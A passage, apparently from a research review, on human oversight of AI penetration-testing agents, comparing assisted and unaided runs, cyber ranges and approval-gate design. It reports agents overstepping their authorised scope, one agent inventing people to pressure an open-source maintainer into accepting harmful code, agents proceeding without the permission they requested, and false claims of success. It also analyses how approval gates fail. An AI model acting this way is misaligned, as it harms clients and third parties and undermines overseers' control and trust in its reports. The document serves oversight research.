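| Constraining: forbidding something or stopping work in progress | 21.5% | 45.7% |
| Informing: passing on an observation or other facts | 17.3% | 26.0% |
| Approving: accepting a proposal or letting work continue | 17.1% | 16.1% |
| Checking: asking for a status report or verification | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| Correcting: pointing out an error | 3.5% | 20.0% |

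After about two thirds of all interventions, the agent stayed on the same line of attack. Testers could still influence what it did within that line. One tester, for instance, chose one of the agent's proposals for taking the current attack further, which changed its next step but not its target. When the agent did change course after an intervention, the comparison can't show that the intervention was the cause, since the agent sometimes changes course by itself.

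Slightly more than half of the interventions were replies to an agent that had paused to wait for the tester. Testers issued only about 41 constraints in those replies and the other 202 on their own initiative. A tester who only answers requests may therefore rarely constrain the agent, but the agent may also have tended to pause at points where there was little to forbid.

Testers who intervened more often tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Intervening may have raised scores, but a test that is going well also gives the tester more to decide. Of two testers whose agents each processed about 500 million tokens, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, and the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. A third tester intervened only 27 times and scored 126, but that tester's agent processed about three times as many tokens.

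### A choice from a menu

In one run, the agent proposed several directions, including testing a network outside the authorised scope. The tester selected that option, and the agent treated the selection as authorisation and started testing. It later recognised that the original scope did not include the network, but it carried on because the tester had approved.

The tester may only have meant that this direction looked the most promising, but the agent treated the reply as permission to pursue it. The menu did not distinguish between choosing a tactic and changing the scope.

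At call 90, the agent might offer to finish mapping network B, try the recovered login on the backup server, or look for a route into C. A tester who picks the second option is choosing a tactic, but the tester has no authority to reverse the company's decision to exclude network D. A harness could check each option against the scope before showing it, so that the tester never sees a forbidden target offered as an ordinary next step.

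In another run, the agent identified targets outside the scope, and the tester explicitly forbade testing them. The agent did not carry out the actions it had proposed. A human veto can therefore work, but only if the tester notices that a proposed action should be blocked.

### Which results a stronger model would change

The experiment used one network and one model, and the survey sample was also narrow. Respondents volunteered through security communities and personal contacts, and 160 of the 167 responses came from IP addresses in mainland China, where the available models and the rules on their use may differ from those elsewhere.

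The single run without a human is the weakest part of the comparison. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and models together can get further than either alone. But even if the agent alone had the same 65 percent chance of getting inside as the assisted testers, a single run would fail 35 percent of the time. The agent alone also scored higher than the average assisted tester. The experiment is good evidence that testers score higher with an agent's help, but it isn't evidence that adding a tester improves on the agent alone.

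The researchers chose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash partly because it could work on authorised tests without frequent safety-related interruptions, and partly for its results on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, it scored 88.1 on CyberGym, ahead of every rival with a listed score, but had clear gaps on other tests. Stronger models were available by the end of 2026.

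Stronger models can already get into a network unaided. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a simulated network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, Yu and colleagues' finding that the agent needed a person to reach internal systems probably doesn't hold for the best current models.

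Two studies from the research organisation RAND show how quickly such results go out of date. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial in which half of 157 people had access to 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Access mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack, and almost nobody completed the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with the 2026 models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. They report that it solved each one in under an hour, while a person did little more than deal with hung processes. The models had improved, but the division of work had also changed, because people used the models as chatbots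 in the first study and the agent ran the commands in the second.

A stronger model would not necessarily overreach less. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 web security tasks in which the only way to reach the objective was to break the stated scope, so the best an agent could do was stop without finishing the task. The models stayed in scope in 34.4 to 86.7 percent of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81.1 percent of the tasks without restrictions and stayed in scope in 70.0 percent of runs with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71.1 percent and stayed in scope in only 34.4 percent. The model that stayed in scope most often was also one of the two least capable, so it may sometimes have done so because it couldn't find a way to reach the objective.

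These rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary test, where an agent usually has legitimate ways to make progress. The AI judge that reviewed the runs also flagged some that a human expert considered compliant. But the results show that more capable agents are not consistently better at staying within scope. Overall, it made little difference whether the restriction came in a casual message or a formal brief with its own rules of engagement.

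### People and agents in live competitions

Competitions provide a different view because participants are racing and each challenge has a known answer. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. They could use an assistant running 2025 Claude models, and the researchers analysed the resulting 2,299 chat messages.

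Beforehand, 80 percent of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but they most commonly pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Most had also said they preferred to understand a suggested command before running it. But the median time between a suggestion and the participant's message with the output was 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1 percent of suggested commands after reviewing them. The challenges' author, who read some of the logs, concluded that these users had become an interface between the model and the computer.

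Kobayashi and colleagues had a person read each command in their semi-autonomous system because models invent things and some commands can damage a machine. Tang and colleagues' participants could also refuse commands but almost never did, which is a warning for designs that depend on this check. The participants had little to lose from a bad command in a contest, however, so the result may not carry over to a live customer portal.

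Participants' knowledge still helped. Those with more experience of using AI succeeded in 62 percent of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27 percent for those with little experience. The best teams gave the model information it couldn't have had otherwise, for instance that a server's replies seemed to be deliberately delayed. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, found a similar pattern when it compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that did not. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that elite teams with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The company did not assign the agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed in other ways.

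Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the university challenges. The best one scored 4,900 points in about four hours of running time, enough for second place among the human teams. Its developers then reran it on the five challenges it had failed, watching it and stepping in occasionally. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and put the agent first.

In one of those two, the agent had used its whole budget trying to start a graphical program on a machine with no display. A person told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that the firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code, and the agent did the rest. The gain from human guidance is uncertain, because the developers knew their own system well and a further attempt without help might have solved one of the challenges too. But this kind of help takes little time, and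 it got the agent past obstacles that had stopped it.

### Which human contributions the evidence supports

Human testers' best-supported contribution is redirecting an agent that has stopped making progress. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the agent running alone kept working on one web application in the public-facing zone and never got past it. One tester saw the agent stall on the same application, moved it to a different one, and got inside. When another tester's agent reported that it had exhausted its options, the tester told it to keep looking, and it found a way in. A third tester accepted a similar report and stopped. At least the first of these reports was wrong, and the outcome depended on whether the tester believed it. Testers will probably contribute less in this way as models improve.

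People also add value when they check results against the evidence. The experts rejected 25.5 percent of the assisted group's 411 candidate findings, compared with about 19 percent of the unassisted group's 139. All 20 assisted testers had used the agent to prepare their reports. One report described a suspected password weakness as an account takeover, although nobody had reset a password or logged in. Another tester who suspected the same weakness made the agent state that it had not completed the attack. A third tried to reproduce a result with the agent's demonstration and found that it failed, and the agent then corrected the demonstration and the report. More capable models may make fewer such errors, but a client still needs to know which findings someone has reproduced.

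There is much weaker evidence that human testers keep the agent within its limits, which is the contribution practitioners value most. Three quarters of the assisted testers went out of scope, and four of them recorded more out-of-scope actions than the agent did alone. Some testers did stop individual actions. But Yu and colleagues did not include anyone whose only job was to watch the scope. Their testers had eight hours to find as much as they could, which gave them a reason to accept an agent's suggestion to go further.

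## What agents achieve when no human decides

Yu and colleagues' experiment had only one unaided run, which is too little evidence for judging agents that work alone. Other researchers have let agents work for hours on a live university network, millions of lines of code and simulated company networks. A person watched some of these agents throughout, while the others worked with nobody watching.

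### ARTEMIS on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents and ten paid professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional agreed to work at least ten hours, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of the longer agent runs.

The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that keeps a task list and notes. The supervisor starts as many sub-agents as it needs, each with a prompt written for its task. A triage module then tries to reproduce each suspected weakness before ARTEMIS submits it. To run for many hours, ARTEMIS divides a run into sessions and summarises its progress between them. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other used five models for the supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

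Each finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to detect and exploit.

| Harness | Model | Valid submissions | Score | Professionals outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Five supervisor models, with Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 of 11 (82%) | 95.2 | 9 of 10 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 of 11 (55%) | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
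| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 23.6 | None |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 19.4 | None |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, behind a professional who scored 111.4 points. This ranking doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since the agent was also second on severity alone and third on both difficulty and the number of valid findings. But each version ran only once, and all the models date from 2025.

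GPT-5's results depended heavily on the harness. The model outscored half the professionals when run in ARTEMIS (one of them by only 0.2 points), two when run in Codex and none when run in CyAgent. Run length probably explains much of this, because Codex ended its run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours. On short capture-the-flag exercises, GPT-5 did about equally well in ARTEMIS (48.6 percent solved) and CyAgent (45.9 percent), so ARTEMIS seems to have helped the model organise a long test without making it better at the individual steps. Three other harnesses produced no findings, because the model refused the task in two of them and the third, Incalmo, stalled during reconnaissance.

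ARTEMIS made more false claims than the professionals, eight of whom made none. In one case it reported that default passwords had worked, because the server's reply carried a code that normally signals success. The server had sent it back to the login page after each failed attempt, which anyone using a browser would have seen.

ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-console page. ARTEMIS struggled with the page, reported some minor faults in it and moved on. It found the serious weakness only in later trials that pointed it at the machine. Working in text helped it on an old server whose outdated encryption modern browsers rejected. The professionals gave up when their browsers failed, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

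The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour in model fees. The better version, which outscored nine professionals, cost $59 an hour, not counting the people who watched it. Lin and colleagues estimate that a professional in the United States costs about $60 an hour.

### The people watching ARTEMIS

Lin and colleagues classify ARTEMIS as fully autonomous, and no person chose its targets or wrote its commands. However, a member of the research team watched every session and could end it by killing the agent's process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. The university's IT staff knew about the test, and one of them monitored the network during each session. The staff also manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked.

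The runs therefore had a human on the loop throughout, and in the loop for the flagged actions. They are good evidence that an agent can plan a long test without help, but much weaker evidence of what happens when nobody is watching or when defenders treat the agent as an intruder.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, for which teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the rules barred teams from interacting with their systems after deployment. The organisers assigned new programs during the competition, and each system had to keep running by itself. This fits the definition of full autonomy, since people set up the systems beforehand and checked the repairs afterward but made no decisions in between.

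The organisers had planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code, according to DARPA. Together, the systems found 54 of them and repaired 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives these results as 77 and 61 percent, while DARPA's results announcement gives 86 and 68 percent. The higher percentages match the same counts divided by 63, the number of challenges in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The lower percentages better measure the share of planted flaws the systems found and repaired, because they are based on all 70.

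The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 repairs for them. All 11 repairs were for Java programs, although six of the flaws were in C programs.

A repair took 45 minutes on average, and DARPA puts the cost per successful task at about $152. A successful task could be demonstrating a flaw, repairing one, assessing a bug report or a bundle of these, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw, so $152 is not the cost of finding a new flaw. Total spending was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real. That is still within the range of bug bounties, which run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

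The competition shows that unattended agents can do useful work when mistakes do little harm. The systems had the source code, and a bad repair lost points but did not damage a live service. Even so, *SoK* (2026), a study based on the organisers' data, found a persistent gap between what the techniques could do and how reliable the complete systems were.

### Attack ranges in 2026

Penetration testing without source code is harder, but progress has been very fast. AISI measures this progress on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must complete a whole attack by itself. Taking over the company network in The Last Ones requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and Zero Energy is the newest and hardest range.

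| Results published in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

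The April result, in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, was the first time any model had finished The Last Ones. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the number of complete solutions a few weeks later. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on the first two ranges and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing budget, without levelling off.

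Zero Energy took five months to build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. OpenAI's system card rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest level, and Thesis9 says AISI's results support the rating.

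These networks lacked defences that many companies have. In The Last Ones, the model started with access to the network, faced no defenders or defensive software, and was not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team to respond to them, and it contained no cloud systems or real users. Neither range tests whether a model can stay hidden from people who are looking for it.

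Other evidence suggests that models have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports success rates of 100 percent in simulated network attacks and 52 percent in evading detection, compared with 94 and 51 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. AISI's range was also hardened, so the outcome depends on how a target is defended, and results from one range cannot represent all ranges.

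### From single stages to a whole test

The December 2026 review of 111 studies, by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, covered experiments from 2025 and 2026 and divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to maintaining access. Markovic reports that the review found that success at single stages does not carry over to whole tests. On one benchmark it cites, agents completed the entire sequence 31 percent of the time.

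This is partly because the risk of failure accumulates across stages. An agent that succeeds at each of seven stages 85 percent of the time would complete all seven only 32 percent of the time (0.85⁷) if the stages were independent. In practice, each stage depends on information from earlier ones, and the reviewers found that agents lose track of logins, sessions and network routes as they move between stages. Agents may assign a login to the wrong machine or keep using a route that no longer exists. According to the reviewers, this kind of outdated information causes most failures to move between machines.

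In the four-network test, an agent might record at call 60 that it has a working session on a machine in network B. The machine then restarts at call 80, which ends the session. If the agent still treats the session as open at call 110, it may take the failed commands as proof that network C is unreachable and stop looking for a way in.

The Zero Energy results suggest that the newest models handle these transitions much better than the models in most of the reviewed studies. But an agent can solve a range every time by completing one route and still miss most of the others, whereas a client wants to know about as many weaknesses as possible.

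### What a company gains from an unattended agent

The best arguments for leaving people out of a run are wider coverage, lower cost and the ability to repeat the test.

An agent can follow several leads at once. Whenever a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS started a sub-agent to investigate, and up to eight ran at once. One professional noted a vulnerable server but never returned to it, while others went on to report it. Agents may also try combinations that people overlook. AISI used models to examine one of its own computing platforms, and one found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user reach other users' data. Model fees came to under £150, and AISI thinks routine review would probably have missed the problem.

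However, the better version of ARTEMIS found only nine distinct weaknesses on the university network, while the ten professionals together found 49, most of which only one or two of them reported. The professionals had different habits, whereas ten copies of the agent would probably have missed many of the same weaknesses as one copy did.

The cost advantage is clearer with the latest models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, which would pay a $60-an-hour professional for less than three hours. On top of the model fees, a company has to pay someone to check the findings and undo the agent's changes.

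Agents are cheap enough to run that a company can repeat a test after every major change to its network, while a company that hires people may test only occasionally. Reliability has also improved, from 3 solutions in 10 attempts to 12 in 12, although a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still have a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts.

### Side effects and cleanup

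An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows what can go wrong when nobody follows a run closely. AISI was comparing seven models on two ranges. The agents had internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

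The worst of these actions was one agent's attempt to plant harmful code in open-source software. The agent invented several people and used them to press the software's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI acknowledges, however, that in several cases people's vigilance prevented harm that no technical barrier would have stopped.

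The agents were trying to solve their assigned task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. But agents also overreached in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not specifically told them to avoid using the internet in this way, and does not yet know how well they understood that their targets were real.

The software developer Simon Willison calls the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet connection and the disabled filters. He is right that AISI's configuration made the actions possible, and a firewall would have blocked them. But the behaviour also went unnoticed from 25 July until 28 July, when AISI discovered it only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Once people knew, they stopped every run within an hour.

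ARTEMIS, by contrast, never went out of scope. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only two of Lin and colleagues' agent runs lasted many hours. If 8 percent of runs went out of scope, as at AISI, two runs would both stay in scope about 85 percent of the time.

The problem persists in later models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes similar behaviour in simulated tests, which OpenAI disclosed in the model's system card. GPT-6 Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it. Such requests give a person control only if the harness holds the action until the person answers.

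An agent can also cause harm within scope by leaving changes behind. Suppose the agent creates an account on a machine in A at call 40 to keep its foothold. If the summary at call 70 omits the account, the agent may not remove it when the test ends, and a real intruder could later use it. A controller that logs every change, and keeps the log outside the model's context, can produce a complete list for cleanup.

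AISI's agents left accounts and files on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, along with public messages offering to cooperate. Later agents found and used them, and AISI then had to work with GitHub to remove what remained. Because later agents reused this material, the ten runs were not fully independent, so their number may not reliably show how often an agent would start such behaviour by itself.

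The reviewers Markovic describes want testing systems to restore every file, service, permission and scheduled task that an agent changes, and researchers to measure how well the systems do this. They also call for records of locked accounts and disrupted services. Restoration needs a separate measure. Lin and colleagues' score, for example, rewards severe and difficult findings but would give the same total to an agent that restored everything and one that restored nothing.

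### False claims of success

If no person checks the results during a run, an agent can base all its later work on a false success. ARTEMIS has a triage module meant to catch such errors, but 2 of the 11 submissions from its better version and 5 of the 11 from the other were invalid. A person who reads the final report can reject a false finding, but by then the agent may already have spent hours building on it.

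A correct final answer may not show that an agent solved the problem. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts at capture-the-flag challenges by six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They found an attack that explained how the agent got the flag for only 62 to 87 percent of the correct flags, depending on the benchmark.

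Most flags submitted without a demonstrated attack were probably not made up. Some could be read without an attack. Human reviewers examined 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning and judged that the model had worked out 115 and recalled nine from training. But when Milner and colleagues counted only flags with a demonstrated attack, every model's score fell by 17 to 23 percent and the ranking changed. This matters more in a penetration test than in a contest because the client is paying for evidence of the weakness. A harness for unattended tests should therefore check both the result and the steps that led to it.

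### Knowledge of the business

An unattended agent also has to decide whether proving a finding is worth the disruption. Lin and colleagues point out that even a large scan, often the first step in a test, can slow down critical services.

Experiments have hardly tested this kind of judgement, partly because simulated networks have no customers to lose. Real people depended on the university network, and the researchers observed no unsafe actions there, but IT staff were present to notice trouble. The closest evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, where a repair could stop the demonstrated attack and pass the program's tests but still be wrong, so the organisers checked the repairs by hand.

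A company can supply some of this knowledge before the run, for example by listing its fragile machines and quiet hours, but only what someone thinks to write down. If the sales team starts a promotion on the morning of the test, the customer portal may be busy during an hour listed as quiet.

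## What an approval gate guarantees

The harness can hold the exploit at call 15 until a tester answers, even though the approval request doesn't include how busy the customer portal is. Wang, Li and Tian found this kind of runtime approval in 15 of 21 production agent systems. They credit it with strong security guarantees because a person consents to every sensitive action, but the actual guarantee is much narrower.

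An approval gate guarantees that actions the harness classifies as needing approval run only with recorded approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual arrangement: the harness refuses anything that matches a deny rule, runs anything that matches an allow rule, and sends the rest to a person.

Code can enforce an approval gate well, even when an agent tries to act before it has approval. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test with agents that develop financial trading strategies. In 22 of 30 cases, the agent asked to start building a dataset before it had the required approval. The harness blocked all 22 requests when it enforced the gate and let all of them through when it didn't. The guarantee still depends on the enforcement code being correct. Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems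 in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found none with a proof that its enforcement is correct.

A recorded approval does not guarantee that an action is safe or in scope, or that the tester understood the request. If the tester approves the exploit at call 15 and the portal crashes, the gate has still worked as designed. The client excluded network D, so the tester cannot bring it into scope by approving the connection at call 90, just as the tester whose agent took a menu choice as permission could not. The log entry is also the same whether the tester studied the request for ten minutes or clicked without reading it.

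### Five premises

After a test, the testing firm might tell its client: "A person approved every risky step, so the run was safe." This argument needs five premises:

1. Every risky action reached the gate.
2. Each request showed the action's real effect.
3. The reviewer judged each request correctly.
4. What ran was what the reviewer approved.
5. Safe steps add up to a safe run.

If any of these is false, a run can do harm even though the log contains a yes for every request.

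### Actions that never reach the gate

Suppose the harness requires approval for exploits but not for ordinary logins, since a test involves many of them. The connection at call 90 is an ordinary login with a valid password, so the tester never receives an approval request, and the agent enters the payroll server without breaking any of the gate's rules.

Some harnesses use a model to decide which actions may run without human approval. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on administrative tasks such as deleting old files. The checkers approved 54, 93 and 80 percent, respectively, of the out-of-scope actions that their agents proposed. Stronger checking models brought no real improvement. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only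 because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

The main problem was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in earlier tool output. When the researchers gave the checkers a statement of whose files, which environment and which component the agent could change, the checkers missed only 8 to 26 percent of the same actions. When the agents had the statement from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

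A penetration test already has written rules of engagement that could supply an agent's scope statement. However, the agents in Yu and colleagues' experiment also had explicit limits, and 15 of 20 assisted testers still went out of scope. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues' agents could finish their short tasks within the limits, whereas an agent that spends eight hours breaking into a network keeps finding attractive targets outside them. Yang and colleagues also took their scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, which made them more complete than real rules usually are.

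Clear rules don't help if the checker gives them too little weight. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's checker rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, mostly because it rated their impact as small or reversible. In a penetration test, scanning network D is overreach even if the scan is gentle.

The harness could avoid classification errors by holding every call for approval. The tester would then have to answer about 200 requests, and the resulting approval fatigue might lead them to turn the gate off. Automatic approval of the agent's actions was a contributing cause in 80 of the 290 reports of file misuse and related flaws that Zhong and colleagues collected.

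### A command and its effect

In 31 of the 290 reports, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Some commands were long and hard to interpret. Others were short but ran code that the request didn't show, such as a project's setup script. Approving that one routine line authorises everything in the script. The agent may also lack information about a command's effects. In one report, it erased a file and immediately displayed a message that no problems had occurred.

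The request at call 15 might similarly read "run the portal check on the web server in A". If the script for that check restarts the server, the tester has approved an interruption to the customer portal, even though nothing on the screen showed it would happen.

One remedy is to run the command first and ask for approval afterwards. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox with no network connection. Caper records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A model then compares this record with the user's task. If the model approves, the harness keeps the result. Otherwise, the harness restores the earlier state.

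Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command but a safe version of the tool. Caper blocked the command in 84.3 percent of the dangerous tasks and 1.0 percent of the twins. Without the report of effects, the same model blocked 61.8 percent of the twins, because it could not tell the two versions apart from the text alone.

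Caper can undo only what happens inside its sandbox, and most of a penetration test happens outside it. A rehearsal on a copy of the company's web server might reveal that the exploit crashes that version of the software, but it wouldn't show the effect on customers, because the copy would have none. For many actions, the tester can only predict the effects. Wu and colleagues also tested predictions, by having the model infer each command's effects from its text and the files it referred to. Predicted effects reduced the rate of harm as much as observed effects did, but the model still blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins.

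### Whose judgement the gate records

A reviewer can give the wrong answer to an accurate request. The tester at call 90 may see the server's address and not remember that it belongs to D. A harness can prevent this mistake by comparing the address with the exclude list before requesting approval. Other mistakes are harder to prevent, and reviewers can also be deliberately misled.

Wang, Li and Tian defend human judgement because some facts about what a user wants are missing from the prompt, so no model can infer them, however capable it is. A developer who approves changes to their own project knows many of those facts, but a penetration tester often doesn't, because the systems belong to a client. For the exploit at call 15, someone who runs the portal could better judge the likely disruption, while the tester could better judge whether a gentler test would prove the same weakness. The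 decision requires both judgements, so a gate that accepts approval from either person alone is not enough.

### Changes between the yes and the action

Suppose the tester approves a script that tests one server. Before running the script, the agent corrects an error in it and adds a second server to its targets. If the harness recorded only the script's name, it will treat the new version as approved. *Reliable Before Profitable* describes the same problem with trading strategies, where the recorded approval can still refer to an earlier version after someone changes the strategy.

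The usual solution is to bind the approval to the action. The harness records exactly what the tester approved, including the command, the contents of any script, the target's address and an expiry time. Immediately before execution, it compares the action with that record. If they differ, the action needs a new approval request.

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested how far binding helps. In one experiment, Claude Code had approval for an exact command that saves a set of changes to a project, but the project's settings made the command also include another file. No attacker was involved and the agent did not alter the command, yet in 9 of 20 runs (45 percent) it saved a change that the approval did not cover. Wang set up the project to make this possible, so the figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary work.

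Wang then designed a token that binds each approval to seven fields: the person, the agent, the session, the tool, its inputs, the permitted scope and the expiry time. When he replayed the recorded runs, the token stopped other agents and later sessions from using an approval. But it made a difference in only one of the 20 runs with the extra file, because every field still matched and only the effect had changed. A firewall or a restricted file system can limit such effects because it acts where they occur.

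Standing approvals further weaken the link between what a user approves and what the agent may do. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks Codex to replace one word in one file. One option on the approval screen also permits all later commands of the same type, so a user who chooses it can approve edits that haven't been proposed yet.

### How much a gate stops

The first four premises are about individual actions, and a simple formula combines them:

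share of harmful actions stopped = *c* × *d* × *b*

Here *c* is the share of harmful actions that reach the gate. *d* is the share of those that the reviewer recognises and refuses, and it depends on both the information in the request and the reviewer's judgement. *b* is the share of refusals that hold because the harness has bound the decision to the action that would run. A refusal fails to hold if, for example, the agent can do the same thing under an earlier standing approval.

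If *c* = 0.9, *d* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.95, the gate stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77 percent, of harmful actions. Almost a quarter still run, even though each part works at least 90 percent of the time. The result cannot exceed the smallest of the three factors. If a harness sent a reviewer only the actions that Claude Code's checker blocked in Yang and colleagues' original test, *c* would be 11/24, or 46 percent, and even a perfect reviewer could stop no more than that.

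The formula is correct only if each factor is measured on the actions that got past the previous stage. Multiplying overall averages gives the right answer only if the failures are independent, and they may not be, since an action that the harness lets through as routine will often look routine to the tester too. The formula also gives every harmful action the same weight, although crashing a portal is much worse than running one unnecessary scan. It assumes that the reviewer is as careful at the end of the day as at the start, and that the agent does not try again after a refusal. If the agent rewords a refused request twice, and the reviewer has an independent 90 percent chance of refusing each version, the reviewer will refuse all three only 73 percent of the time.

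A gate that stops most harmful actions can still let at least one through in many runs. If the agent proposes three harmful actions and the gate has an independent 77 percent chance of stopping each, it stops all three only 46 percent of the time. A firewall that drops all traffic to D doesn't depend on any of the three factors, which is a good reason to use one for limits that code can check.

### When approved steps make an unsafe run

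Actions that are harmless alone may do damage in combination. One scan of the customer portal has little effect, but 40 scans in the same hour could slow it down for everyone. A tester who considers each request separately could reasonably approve all 40.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an agent that could share a limited amount of information from a calendar. Each action was permissible by itself, but in 22 of 60 runs the total went beyond what the user had agreed to. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose only reduced the failures to 20 in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented all of them and blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. A second model never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so how often the problem occurs depends on the agent.

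A harness can add up scans just as easily. A gate can enforce limits of this kind if it keeps a record of earlier actions. But some policies can't be enforced by any gate, even one with a complete record and a perfect reviewer.

### Schneider's result

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a single run, step by step, and stopping it before a violation. He defines a policy *P* as a test on the set *S* of all the runs that a system can produce. A monitor can enforce *P* only if it meets three conditions:

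- *P* reduces to a test *p* on individual runs, so that *P*(*S*) holds exactly when *p* holds for every run in *S*.
- Once *p* fails for a partial run, it fails for every continuation of that run.
- If *p* fails for a run, it has already failed after some finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties. Informally, a safety property forbids some definite bad event. "Never connect to network D" is a safety property because a violation happens at a particular call and nothing later can repair it.

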